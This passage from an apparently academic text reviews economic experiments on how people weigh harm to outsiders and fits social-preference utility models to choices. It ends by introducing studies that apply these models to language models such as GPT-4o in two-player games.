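The outsider loses h as soon as one player cooperates. This rule comes from the market that the game imitates, in which two firms each choose between a high collusive price and a price war. If only one firm charges the high price, its rival takes all the customers by charging slightly less, so the customers still pay almost the full collusive price. The rerun is a chapter, written with Engel, in Zhurakhovska's (2014) dissertation, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*. Zhurakhovska and Engel did not mention the market in their instructions because students know that collusion is illegal and might have refused for that reason.

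The effect of cooperating depends on the partner. The next table shows how each payoff changes when a player cooperates instead of defecting. This table and the thresholds that follow are calculated from the payoff table.

| Change in payoff to | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| the player | −5.00 | −2.45 |
| the partner | +5.00 | +7.55 |
| the pair together | 0 | +5.10 |
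| the outsider | 0 | −h |

If the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates gives the partner €5, and the outsider loses h whatever the player does. The player's choice changes the totals only if the partner defects. Cooperating then adds €5.10 to the pair's total and takes h from the outsider. A player who counts both members equally should therefore cooperate whenever 5.10 exceeds ωh, where ω is the weight the player gives to the outsider's loss, however likely the partner is to cooperate. A total-welfare maximiser stops cooperating once the harm passes €5.10, while a coalition-payoff maximiser cooperates at any level of harm.

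The 2012 experiment used eleven harms, from €0.30 to €9.30, including some at which these two types behave differently. It could not distinguish a coalition-payoff maximiser from a player with moderate concern for the outsider, because a player with an ω of 0.5 keeps cooperating until the harm reaches €10.20. The group gain also never varied, so the data cannot be used to estimate players' response to gain separately, as the logistic model requires.

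Self-interest is harder to separate from concern for the outsider here than in the farm game. Draining the marsh pays the agent, but cooperating here costs the player €2.45 or €5, so a selfish player defects. A player who wants to protect the outsider also defects, so the overall level of cooperation is a poor measure of ω. It is better to estimate ω from how cooperation changes as the harm grows.

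### Two experiments with opposite results

Each treatment in the 2012 experiment had 48 active players. Players whose cooperation could harm the outsider chose whether to cooperate at each of the eleven levels of harm (the strategy method). In the baseline, where cooperation did no harm, 43.75% of players cooperated. When the outsider would lose €9.30, 33.33% cooperated. Cooperation did not differ significantly from the baseline at any level of harm.

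With so few players, that is weak evidence of indifference. A standard 95% interval for the difference at €9.30 runs from a fall of about 30 percentage points to a rise of about 9. The third of players who still cooperated at that harm are more informative. If only payoffs motivated them and they weighted both members equally, each had an ω below 0.55. If they favoured themselves over the partner, the outsider's weight relative to the partner's must have been even lower.

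Engel and Zhurakhovska also asked players what they expected of others, and players were far more pessimistic when cooperation did harm. Their behavior in a separate dictator game, in which a participant shares money with someone who has no say, barely predicted their choices. This is less surprising given that a generous player has reason both to help the partner by cooperating and to spare the outsider by defecting.

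In the rerun at the University of Bonn, the researchers assigned each player either one level of harm to the outsider (€0.30, €2.10 or €4.80) or a game with no outsider. Each condition had 48 active players, except the €2.10 condition, which had 44. After choosing, players guessed how many others in their session had cooperated and could earn up to €2 for accuracy. They then played a second game with new partners, in which the outsider lost money only if both players cooperated.

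| Harm | Cooperated, when one cooperator was enough to cause harm | Average guess about others in that game | Cooperated, when harm required both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | – |
| €0.30 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| €2.10 | 20% | 41% | 23% |
| €4.80 | 12.5% | 44% | 4% |

The average guesses are calculated from the coefficients in Zhurakhovska's regression, which predicts cooperation from the size of the harm and each player's guess. In the main game, the drop in cooperation from the baseline was statistically significant at harms of €2.10 and €4.80, both before and after adjusting for players' guesses. The drop at €0.30 could have been chance.

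The two experiments had conflicting results for both behaviour and expectations. In 2012, players cooperated nearly as often when it took money from a bystander, though they expected much less cooperation from others. In 2014, they cooperated far less but expected only slightly less cooperation from others. At €4.80, the average player thought 44% of the others would cooperate, but only 12.5% did.

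The most obvious explanation for the disagreement between the experiments is the use of eleven questions in a row. A player who settles on an answer at €0.30 may repeat it ten times to be consistent. But a list of rising harms could just as easily have drawn players' attention to the harm and made them respond to it more. The experiments also had different participants, and with samples this small, some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

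The 2014 result deserves more weight because each player faced one concrete decision in the main game and the drop in cooperation was large. The researchers revised the preprint in August 2014 to report that harm significantly reduces cooperation, and the journal version, *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014), has the same finding. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*.

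The baseline game had no third person, so some of the fall in cooperation from 50% to 35% when a harm of €0.30 was added may be a reaction to the outsider's presence. Comparing the smallest and largest harms isolates the effect of harm better, because an outsider was present in both cases. Cooperation fell significantly between them, from 35% to 12.5%.

### A fall that comes too early

All three harms in the rerun are below €5.10, so cooperating when the partner defects still raises the total across all three participants. Neither a total-welfare maximiser nor a coalition-payoff maximiser should therefore have reacted. A player who counts both members equally would defect at €4.80 only if ω were above 1.06, and at €2.10 only if it were above 2.4. It is hard to believe that nearly a third of the students valued a stranger's euro at more than twice their own.

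Ordinary self-interest can explain an early fall in cooperation with much smaller weights. Suppose a player gives her partner and the outsider each half the weight she gives herself, and thinks her partner will cooperate with probability 0.2. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth −5 + 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 to her. If the partner defects, it is worth −2.45 + 0.5 × 7.55 − 0.5h, or about 1.33 − 0.5h. The expected value of cooperating is therefore 0.56 − 0.4h, so she stops at a harm of €1.40. An experimenter who assumed that she weighted herself and her partner equally would divide 5.10 by 1.40 and report an ω of 3.6, although her true weight on the outsider relative to her partner is 1.

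This account also has a problem, because it implies that optimism should make such players less cooperative, whereas optimists in Bonn cooperated much more. Even without harm, the same player would defect if she thought her partner more than about 35% likely to cooperate, because her cooperation would then mostly benefit someone already doing well. But according to the regression, a player in Bonn who expected everyone to cooperate was about 97 percentage points more likely to do so than one who expected nobody to.

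Economists call people who cooperate when they expect others to cooperate *conditional cooperators*, and a utility function that contains only weighted payoffs does not account for their behavior. Part of the correlation between choices and guesses may also arise because players' choices influenced their guesses. Players reported their guesses after choosing, and people who have just defected may find it comfortable to assume that others did too. In either case, controlling for the guesses in a regression does not ensure that the remaining effect of harm measures only concern for the outsider.

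The game in which harm required both players to cooperate makes it seem even less likely that players wanted the largest total payoff. When the harm was €4.80, the regression for that game implies that players thought about 34% of others would cooperate. With that expectation, cooperating adds an average of 0.66 × 5.10 ≈ €3.37 to the pair's payoff and costs the outsider 0.34 × 4.80 ≈ €1.63. A player maximising total welfare should therefore cooperate, but only 4% did. Everyone had played the main game first, which may have lowered cooperation, although they had not yet received any feedback.

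In the journal version, Engel and Zhurakhovska rule out inequity aversion, reciprocity and a preference for efficiency, and conclude that only guilt aversion fits their data. They argue that guilt was strongest when the players raised their own payoffs at the outsider's expense. That matches the 4%, because harm occurs in the second game only when both players earn €5, whereas a player who cooperates alone in the main game harms the outsider but ends up with nothing.

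If they are right, ω depends on who profits from the harm as well as on the size of the gain and harm. Two questions with the same G and H could then produce different choices, depending on whether the player or the partner gets the gain. An experimenter can test for this in an AI agent by holding G and H fixed and moving the gain from one member to the other.

### The wish to get further ahead

In 2012, Engel and Zhurakhovska suggested a very different motive, that players wanted to get further ahead of the outsider. Players expected others to cooperate less when cooperation did harm, which should have made them cooperate less too. Their own cooperation hardly fell, so the researchers inferred that something was offsetting the effect of these lower expectations.

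The payoffs allow a test of this idea. When both players defect, each is €2.45 ahead of the outsider. A player who cooperates against a defector earns nothing while the outsider loses h, so the lead becomes h, which is larger only if the harm exceeds €2.45. Against a cooperator, defecting gives a lead of 10 + h and cooperating gives 5 + h. For a player who thinks the partner has a one in three chance of cooperating, cooperating reduces the expected lead if the harm is below €4.95 and increases it if the harm is above that. Players who wanted a lead should therefore have cooperated more as the harm grew.

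In 2012 cooperation was ten points lower at the largest harm than with no harm. The researchers argued that pessimism about others could have hidden a wish to get ahead, but this works only if stated expectations were causing the choices. The rerun is harder to reconcile with their explanation, because cooperation fell as the harm rose while expectations stayed roughly level. Assuming that players cared about the pair's average lead does not solve the problem. Cooperating against a defector raises that lead from €2.45 to €5 + h, so such players would have been more willing to cooperate even at €0.30.

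The motive would matter for measuring ω even if it affected only some people. Suppose a player gives the outsider's payoff a weight of 0.3 and also values each euro of lead over the outsider at 0.3. When the outsider loses a euro, the player's concern for the outsider and pleasure in the larger lead cancel out. The player therefore acts as if the harm didn't matter, and the estimated ω is zero, just as for someone who never thought about the outsider. A stronger wish to get ahead would make the estimate negative.

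If both motives are linear, no choice of payoffs can separate them, and a researcher who only wants to predict choices doesn't need to. The motives predict different choices if relative standing matters more to people who are behind than to people who are ahead. An ω estimated with an outsider who is always poorer would then give wrong predictions for an outsider who starts out richer.

*We Are Not Alone* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2009) reports a repeated game with four active players and three passive outsiders. The active players contributed to a fund that benefited all four of them. Depending on the treatment, contributions helped the outsiders, hurt them or left them unaffected, and the researchers also varied how much money the outsiders started with. Players contributed less whenever they risked ending up with less money than the outsiders, whether the fund helped or hurt the outsiders.

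An agent with a positive ω should not contribute less because outsiders also benefit, so something other than a fixed weight on outsiders' payoffs affected contributions. Disliking falling behind is a different motive from wanting to extend a lead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outsider never overtakes the players, so they had no reason to fear falling behind. Engel and Rockenbach also found that contributions fell when unaffected outsiders were present, which is the reason to distrust the no-outsider baseline in Bonn.

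The result is somewhat fragile, because the emphasis changed between versions of *We are not alone*. An earlier version reported in its abstract that effects on outsiders made almost no difference unless the players had formed an explicit norm about contributing. Contributing also always raised the total across everyone, even when it hurt the outsiders, so the experiment could not have distinguished players who wanted to maximise total welfare from those who wanted to maximise their coalition's payoff, since both would have contributed in full.

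### Outsiders in the next room

Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, made the harm to outsiders larger than the group's gain. Students at Georgia State University formed groups of four, and each student had 20 tokens per round for eight rounds. Each token a student kept was worth 2 cents. Each token contributed to the common fund paid 1 cent to each of the four members and took 3 cents from each of two outsiders. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 1 cent, raised the group's total by 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6 cents in total.

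Delaney and Jacobson point out that both selfish players and total-welfare maximisers should contribute nothing in this game. A player who counts the members equally should contribute only if ω is below one third. Groups contributed 47.3% of their tokens when there were no outsiders and 24.9% when the outsiders came from other groups in the same session. When the outsiders were instead in a separate room, filling in a survey for a fixed payment that the contributions reduced, groups contributed 43.4%, which was not significantly less than with no outsiders.

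Delaney and Jacobson attribute the difference to social distance: people restrain themselves more for those with whom they have more contact. If so, a single ω would be hard to estimate, since the harm per token was the same in both conditions. But the conditions differed in more than contact. Players with outsiders in the same session knew that they might themselves be another group's outsiders, and did not find out until the end. They may have held back because they could easily imagine being harmed, or because they hoped others would hold back too.

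The evidence on distance is also limited. Only ten groups faced outsiders in the other room. Each student played both with and without outsiders, but the order varied. When only the first half of each session was analyzed, the difference between near and remote outsiders was no longer significant. The estimated drop for remote outsiders was 3.9 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, so a real drop of up to about ten points remains possible.

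In other sessions, one member at a time earned 3 cents from each contributed token instead of 1, and the members took turns in this favoured position. This raised the group gain per token from 2 cents to 4 and left the harm at 6. Together with the sessions described above, these sessions come close to the grid needed to estimate ω. The lower two rows show the contributions of members who were not in the favoured position that round.

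| Group gain per token | Outsider harm per token | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | none | 47.3% |
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 24.9% (same session), 43.4% (other room) |
| 4 cents | none | 35.7% |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 36.3% (same session), 31.7% (other room) |

These combinations do not lie on one line, so they meet the formal condition for identifying the coefficients. But without outsiders, members contributed less when the group gain was larger, so the fitted response to gain would be negative, and dividing by it would give a meaningless ω. Members probably contributed less because the researchers could not double the gain without also changing who received it. With the larger gain, most of the benefit went to one person, and members had reason to consider what that person had done for them.

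Members contributed more when the person in the favoured position had been generous during their own turn, and repaid about 0.9 tokens for each token that person had given them. Ordinary members showed no restraint toward outsiders from the same session, even though each token did the same damage as before. A partner in a repeated game can return a favour and an outsider cannot, so loyalty to the group in such a game may partly reflect an expectation of favours in return. An experimenter who wants to measure only the weight an agent gives outsiders should use one-shot choices, or at least partners the agent will not meet again.

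### More victims or a larger loss

In the Bonn experiment, all the harm fell on one person, and it increased when that person lost more. The Munich experiments on group size increased the total harm by adding people who each lost the same amount, and the students stopped responding to increases in group size beyond three or four people. *One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the Munich work, concludes that a substantial fraction of people care about everyone's payoff but give a large group the same weight as a small one.

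These findings are compatible if people judge harm by imagining what happens to one typical victim. Schumacher and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people value a group according to their attitude to a representative member. Raising the loss from €0.30 to €4.80 makes the typical victim worse off, but raising the number of payers from 4 to 32 does not. If so, a weight fitted to choices with one victim would overstate the same person's restraint when the harm falls on many.

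The first Munich experiment also included games that varied the number of payers but kept their total loss constant. Each unit of the good cost the payers 1.5 tokens in total, whether one person paid or six shared the cost. In one of these games, the chooser gained 0.5 tokens per unit and a poorer receiver gained 0.3. Students provided an average of 5.2 units when there was one payer and 6.5 when there were six. G and H were the same in both cases, so an agent with any fixed ω would have provided the same amount.

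That increase has an innocent explanation. Spreading a cost protects the worst-off person from losing too much, and students who had shown most concern for the worst-off accounted for much of the increase. This explanation is less convincing in games where the chooser had no stake and each payer lost one token per unit. There the average student gave a receiver 5.0 units when one person paid and about 3.4 when forty did. With forty payers, the receiver gained 3.4 tokens and the whole group had a net loss of 132.6.

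So the choosers ignored the number of payers even when they had nothing to gain themselves. Schumacher and colleagues used the later experiment, with up to 32 payers, to estimate how common this insensitivity is. About 40% of people were not completely selfish but still ignored the number of payers when they themselves benefited. Roughly as many ignored it when only the receiver benefited. The two groups overlapped, with a correlation of 0.63, and together made up the 65% who were insensitive in at least one of the two situations.

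Schumacher and colleagues represent such choices with a utility function in which the weight on the payers rises with their number and then levels off. How quickly it levels off may depend on what people see. The researchers cite an experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which participants gave to groups of different sizes. A gift to P people was worth about P to the power 0.68 times a gift of the same amount to one person, so ten recipients counted as roughly five. The Munich students behaved as if the power were close to zero once there were three payers.

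Andreoni's participants saw several group sizes, while each Munich student saw only one. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that comparing sizes made Andreoni's participants more consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, players who saw all eleven harms responded less to the level of harm than players who saw one. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that showing an agent several levels will make it more sensitive.

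Kindness in simpler games also did not predict restraint in these. About a quarter of the students who shared their own money most generously with the poor receiver also took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and widely spread. The students who showed the most concern for efficiency in those sharing games behaved like everyone else when a few people gained and many paid.

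## How economists estimate weights on several other people

Most economists who estimate concern for others compare one other person's payoff with the chooser's own. An outsider weight compares the payoffs of two other people, a member and an outsider. An experimenter can use economists' methods to estimate it by measuring each of these payoffs against the chooser's own, or by having the chooser trade the member's payoff directly against the outsider's.

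### Ahead and behind

In the model of Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, the weight depends on who has more. A player's utility is

U = w·(other's payoff) + (1 − w)·(own payoff)

where w equals ρ (rho) when the player is ahead of the other person and σ (sigma) when the player is behind. If ρ is positive and σ is negative, the player dislikes inequality in either direction. If both are positive and ρ is larger, the player wants everyone to have more but cares most about whoever has less.

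The researchers ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. From 903 choices in the two-player games, they estimated that participants put a weight of 0.423 (ρ) on the other person's payoff when they were ahead and −0.014 (σ), which is indistinguishable from zero, when they were behind. A participant who was ahead therefore valued a unit of the other person's payoff at 0.423/0.577, or about 0.73 units of their own. In a version of the model that allows for retaliation, the weight fell by about 0.11 if the other person had just behaved selfishly.

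In one game, a player could take 700 and leave the other person 200, or give up 100 so that both received 600. The unequal split is worth 0.423 × 200 + 0.577 × 700 = 488.5 to the average player, and the equal split is worth 600. With the fitted choice precision of 0.014, the model predicts that 83% of players choose the equal split, and 73% did. In another game, giving up 100 also raised the other person's payoff by 400, but it left the player behind, with 500 against 700. The model predicts that 58% make this sacrifice, but only 33% did. It correctly predicts that fewer players make the sacrifice in the second game, but underestimates how much people dislike ending up behind in this game.

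### The price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) let 176 students divide tokens in any proportion between themselves and a recipient, and varied how much a token was worth to each. (GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is the condition in Afriat's theorem that choices must not contradict each other.) Each student faced eight or eleven problems, with 40 to 100 tokens to divide in each. A token might be worth 1 point to the student who kept it and 2 points to the recipient, or the reverse. All but three students made choices that a well-behaved utility function could explain, allowing for negligible errors.

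The function that fitted best has a *constant elasticity of substitution*:

U = [a·S^c + (1 − a)·O^c]^(1/c)

Here S is the chooser's payoff, O is the other person's, and a is the weight on the chooser. The number c describes how readily the chooser accepts unequal payoffs. If c is 1, only the weighted total matters, and if c is far below zero, only the lower payoff matters, so the chooser equalises the two payoffs. The elasticity is 1/(1 − c), the percentage by which the ratio of the two payoffs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

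About 23% of the students kept everything, 14% always equalised payoffs, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. Andreoni and Miller grouped the other students by which of these patterns they were closest to, and fitted the function to each group. The table shows how many of 75 tokens two of these groups would give away, based on those estimates.

| Group | a | c | Given when tokens are worth double to the recipient | Given when tokens are worth double to the chooser |
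|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to equalising | 0.654 | −0.350 | 26 | 32 |
| Closest to maximising the total | 0.576 | 0.669 | 46 | 7 |

Students who were close to equalising gave more tokens when giving was inefficient, because the recipient then needed more tokens to end up with a similar amount. If tokens had been worth the same to both people, the equalisers would have given 38% and the other group 28%. An experimenter who tested only that case might conclude that the equalisers put more weight on the recipient, although their weight on themselves, a, is higher than the other group's. Distinguishing a person's weights from their tolerance of inequality requires varying how much tokens are worth to each person.

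### Two other people at once

In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added a second recipient. In this part of their study, 65 people each made 50 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and two anonymous participants, A and B, whom the computer drew again for each decision. A graph showed every combination the chooser could afford, and the prices changed at random between decisions. At the end, the computer picked one decision and paid everyone based on it.

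Suppose that in one decision the chooser can keep 75 tokens, give A 75, give B 50, or choose any mixture of the three. The chooser gives up 1 token for each token A receives, while each token taken from B provides 1.5 for A. In another decision, the maximum for B is 100 and the other two limits are the same. Each token taken from B now provides only 0.75 for A, but the trade-off between the chooser and A is still one for one.

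The researchers call the trade-off between oneself and others *preferences for giving*, and the trade-off between two others *social preferences*. Their utility function has a layer for each:

V = [b·A^d + (1 − b)·B^d]^(1/d)

U = [a·S^c + (1 − a)·V^c]^(1/c)

V combines the payoffs of A and B into one number, and U weighs V against the chooser's own payoff, S. The researchers first estimated b and d from how each person split what they gave away. They then used those values to estimate a and c from the total each person gave away. If the two layers are separate, a person's selfishness does not bias the estimate of how they treat A relative to B.

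If A were a member and B an outsider, V would contain the outsider weight, ω. When both have the same payoff, a unit for B is worth (1 − b)/b units for A, so ω = (1 − b)/b. When their payoffs differ, this ratio is multiplied by (A/B)^(1 − d), which raises the weight on B if B has less and d is below 1.

For example, suppose b is 2/3 and d is 0.5, so ω is 0.5 at equal payoffs. If the chooser gives away 60 tokens and the prices are equal, the member gets 48 and the outsider gets 12. If giving to the outsider costs half as much, each gets 40. A second chooser, with a b of 16/17 and a d of −1, has an ω of only 0.0625 at equal payoffs but makes the same split at equal prices, so choices at equal prices can't distinguish the two. At the lower price, the second chooser gives the member 51 and the outsider 18.

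Fisman and colleagues report estimates of both layers for the 29 of 65 people whose preferences they could recover only by fitting the function. The weight on oneself, a, ranged from about a third to almost 1. A and B were interchangeable strangers, so nobody had a reason to favour either, and b should have been close to 0.5. The median estimate of b was 0.503, and 20 of the 29 were between 0.45 and 0.55.

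Two other people's estimates show why b is hard to interpret without d. One person had a b of 0.612, the furthest from 0.5, but a d of −9.4. At equal prices, the fitted function implies that this person splits a gift 51 to 49. Another had a b of 0.453 and a d of 0.93, which implies giving 93% to B, also at equal prices. This last estimate is very imprecise, because someone with a d close to 1 switches almost entirely from one recipient to the other when the price crosses a threshold.

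People differed much more in how they traded equality against efficiency. *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, an earlier version of the study, describes preferences that ranged from utilitarian (caring about the total) to Rawlsian (caring about the worst-off person). People who favoured efficiency over equality when their own money was at stake also tended to do so between two strangers. In the published estimates, c and d have the same sign for 25 of the 29 people. A researcher could therefore use simple giving games to predict how someone will trade equality against efficiency among others, but not whom that person will favour, because this experiment gave people no reason to favour one stranger over another.

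Having many decisions made it less likely that random choices would look consistent. The researchers simulated 25,000 people who chose at random from two-person budgets. With 10 decisions each, about 20% of them scored at least 0.95 on the consistency index, where 1 is perfect. With 50 decisions, only 0.1% did. Of the 65 real people with three-person budgets, 39 scored at least 0.95.

The design has two limitations for measuring an outsider weight. First, the choosers were dividing a gift, so they could withhold money from B but could not take anything B already had. People may weigh a loss they cause more heavily than a gain they fail to provide. Second, someone who keeps everything in all 50 decisions reveals nothing about how they would choose between A and B.

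Fixing the chooser's own payoff solves the latter problem. In two of Charness and Rabin's three-player games, player C chose payoffs for players A and B. C's own payoff was fixed, and C learned it only at the end. In one game, C could give A and B 400 each, or give A 750 and B 375. C chose the unequal split 54% of the time. In the other game, the unequal split gave A 1,200 and B nothing, and C chose it only 18% of the time.

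If A had been a member and B an outsider, the 46% who refused the first unequal split would seem to have an ω of at least 14, because the member would have gained 350 and the outsider would have lost 25. But the experiment had no groups, so restraint towards outsiders cannot explain these refusals. A concern for the worst-off person can. The researchers represent it with a social-welfare function:

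W = δ·(lowest payoff) + (1 − δ)·(sum of payoffs)

If we ignore C's own payoff, the split of 750 and 375 reduces the lowest payoff by 25 and raises the sum by 325, so C should refuse it only if δ (delta) is above about 0.93. The split of 1,200 and 0 reduces the lowest payoff by 400 and raises the sum by 400, so C should refuse it if δ is above 0.5. An experimenter studying members and outsiders should also run the same choices without group labels, to see how much of the apparent ω remains.

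### When the other person has a group

Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, let the weights in Charness and Rabin's function depend on group membership. In their main treatment, they grouped University of Michigan students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each group then used an online chat to work out which artist had painted each of two other pictures. The students then played a series of two-person games, deciding separately how to treat a partner from their own group and one from the other group. Students in control sessions played the games without groups.

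| Partner | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Other group | 0.323 | −0.112 |
| No groups | 0.427 | −0.049 |

Chen and Li call the weight when ahead *charity* and a negative weight when behind *envy*. Students showed 47% more charity and 93% less envy towards a partner from their own group than towards one from the other group. They were also 19 percentage points more likely to reward a partner from their own group for good behaviour, and 13 points less likely to punish one for bad behaviour.

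Each weight is a share of a total that includes the student's own payoff, so dividing 0.323 by 0.474 would not give ω. A student who was ahead valued a unit for a partner from the same group at 0.474/0.526 = 0.90 units of their own payoff, and a unit for a partner from the other group at 0.323/0.677 = 0.48. The implied ω is 0.48/0.90, or about 0.53. Such a student would give up 100 tokens to provide 150 for a partner from the same group, because 0.474 × 150 = 71 is more than 0.526 × 100 = 53. The student would refuse to do so for a partner from the other group, because 0.323 × 150 = 48 is less than 0.677 × 100 = 68.

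For students who were behind, the same calculation gives a meaningless ω of about 13 because the denominator is close to zero. These students were roughly indifferent to gains for their own group and disliked gains for the other group. Experimenters should therefore always report the two weights as well as their ratio.

When students were ahead, they put 0.05 more weight on partners from their own group, and 0.10 less on partners from the other group, than students in the control sessions put on their partners. The labels may therefore have hurt outsiders more than they helped members, although students in the control sessions also skipped the chat and the other preliminary stages.

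In one of those stages, students divided 200 to 400 tokens between a member of their own group and a member of the other group, and could keep nothing for themselves. On average, they gave about two thirds to the member of their own group. ω describes this trade-off, but the split does not determine ω because tokens were worth the same to both recipients. In Fisman and colleagues' function, a split of two to one implies an ω at equal payoffs of 0.71 if d is 0.5, but only 0.25 if d is −1. An experiment that labelled the recipients as Chen and Li did and varied the prices as Fisman and colleagues did would determine both ω and d.

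### Several types or one average

If two thirds of students divided the tokens equally and the rest gave everything to their own group, the average split would also be two to one, even though no student chose that split. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) treats group bias as varying between people. It found that participants from counties where manufacturing's share of employment had fallen most were significantly more likely to be "groupy".

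Economists can look for such differences with a *finite mixture model*, which assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights and choice precision. The researcher estimates the size of each type together with its weights, without specifying in advance what the types are like. *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences* (Carpenter and Robbett, 2022) describes how Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) applied this method to 160 students in Zurich, who made 117 choices between two allocations and repeated them three months later. About 40% of the students were strong altruists, 50% were moderate altruists, and 10% were "behindness averse", meaning that they wanted people who were better off than them to have less. The types were stable over the three months.

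Carpenter and Robbett found the same three types among 194 people they recruited online. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much each type would pay to give a dollar to someone who would still be poorer than them afterward.

| Type | Share | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruist | 51.8% | 0.546 | 0.141 | $1.20 |
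| Moderate altruist | 42.5% | 0.099 | 0.044 | $0.11 |
| Behindness averse | 5.7% | −0.111 | −1.65 | nothing |
| One average for everyone | – | 0.336 | 0.076 | $0.51 |

The average weight describes none of the three types. Suppose each person can give up 30 cents so that someone poorer gets a dollar. A person with the average weight would usually do it, but the fitted model implies that moderate altruists would do it only about a third of the time. Pooling choices from several language models could likewise produce an ω that describes none of them.

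The mixture model also gives the probability that each person belongs to each type. Before seeing any choices, the researcher would give someone a 52% probability of being a strong altruist. If that person agrees to give up the 30 cents, the probability rises to 67%, because strong altruists agree about twice as often as moderate ones. After five such choices, it reaches 96%.

The smallest type represents about 11 of the 194 people, and its choice precision is less than a fifth of either larger type's, so it may include people who answered carelessly. But its motive is probably real. When Andreoni and Miller let 34 students reduce their own payoff and the recipient's together, eight did so, mostly when the recipient would otherwise have received far more than they did.

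### Concern for others or obedience to norms

All these functions assume that people choose according to the payoffs, but people may instead do what they think others would approve of. If so, part of the estimated weight on another person measures obedience to a social norm.

Carpenter and Robbett tested this by adding a term to the utility function:

U = w·(other's payoff) + (1 − w)·(own payoff) + n·N

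N is how socially appropriate the option is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and n is how much the chooser cares about that. To measure N, the researchers asked a separate group of 199 people to rate both options in each of 45 choices. Raters could earn a $5 bonus if their rating on a randomly chosen question matched the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate.

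Without the norm term, the average person would give up about 52 cents to provide a dollar for someone worse off. Adding the term lowered this to about 32 cents. They would also give up roughly 80 cents to a dollar to choose a "very socially appropriate" option over a "very socially inappropriate" one. The weight on people who were better off hardly changed. Raters saw little obligation to help them, so norms could account for less of the altruism toward them.

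The effect differed by type. The weight strong altruists gave others when ahead fell only from 0.546 to 0.531, and norms had no detectable influence on them. Moderate altruists' weight fell from 0.099 to −0.078, which is indistinguishable from zero, and their norm coefficient was large. Carpenter and Robbett renamed this group norm followers, although they still gave a small positive weight to people who were better off than them.

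We can use the renamed type's estimates to recalculate the choice between keeping 30 cents and providing a dollar for someone poorer. With payoffs in cents, and counting only those payoffs, helping is worth −0.078 × 100 − 1.078 × 30 = −40 compared with refusing. Raters who considered choices in which the helper stayed ahead judged costly help 0.82 points more appropriate than refusing, on average. With a norm coefficient of 54.3, this adds 44, which makes helping slightly better than refusing, and the person helps 54% of the time. With the same payoffs but both options equally appropriate, the person would help only 18% of the time.

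Defenders of the standard models can point out that the weight on people who are worse off fell but remained positive and statistically significant for the average person. The norm term also improved the fit only slightly in the main treatment, enough to justify including it under one common statistical criterion but not under another that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

They can also cite a second treatment, in which 205 other people had an excuse to be selfish. If they took too long to decide, the computer chose the option that paid them more. Someone who gave only to appear decent could have let the time run out, or chosen selfishly and let others blame the computer. Yet the average weight when ahead was 0.339, almost the same as the 0.336 in the main treatment. But two other results from this treatment weaken their case. The share of people who were behindness-averse rose from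 5.7% to 12.3%, and adding norms reduced the average weight by more than in the main treatment, from 0.339 to 0.216.

Carpenter and Robbett considered a more radical objection, that everyone follows norms but people disagree about what the norms are. They simulated choosers who always picked the option that a particular rater had called more appropriate. The average weight when ahead in the simulated main treatment was 0.98, nearly three times the weight in the real choices, so pure norm-following does not fit the real choices. But the simulated choosers ignored their own payoffs, so the simulation does not rule out people who weigh a personal idea of the norm against their own payoff and therefore give less.

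Another defence is that a weight only needs to predict choices, whatever motive produces them. Andreoni and Miller's estimates implied that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they had run years earlier, and 20% did. They also expected preferences to shift with features of a game such as anonymity and framing. On this view, a weight is estimated in a setting that includes norms, and should predict well wherever the same norms apply. The norm followers' fall from 54% to 18% suggests how badly it could predict where the norms differ. An experimenter can test for this by keeping every payoff fixed and changing only how appropriate the action seems, for example by telling some choosers that most people in their position refuse to help.

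## Preference models fitted to language models in two-player games

Researchers have fitted the same kinds of utility function to language models, almost always in games with one other player. Leng and Yuan's *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023) was among the first such studies, and its 2024 revision covered eight models. Each model chose between two options that gave 0, 200, 400 or 600 points to itself and to another player. Leng and Yuan then used a regression to measure how closely the choices followed four motives: earning more, getting further ahead of the other player, narrowing the gap between them, and raising their combined total.

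Most models did not act purely out of self-interest, and most tended to raise the combined total. But the regression recorded only which option each motive favoured, not by how much. It treated giving up 200 points to provide 400 for the other player the same as giving up 200 to provide 600, so its coefficients don't show how many points a model would give up for each point the other player gains. The models' explanations are a poor substitute. In one response that Leng and Yuan print, the model could take 400 and leave the other player 200, or take 200 and leave 600. It chose the second option as more equitable, although the gap between the players was twice as large.

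### Eighteen games played by GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used the size of the payoffs as well as their direction. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the eighteen games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's choice. Six were trust games, in which one player can invest and the other can share or keep the proceeds. The other six were ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with little. GPT-4o stated what it would do in each role and estimated how likely other players were to make each choice. The researchers ran every game 50 times, each in a new conversation.

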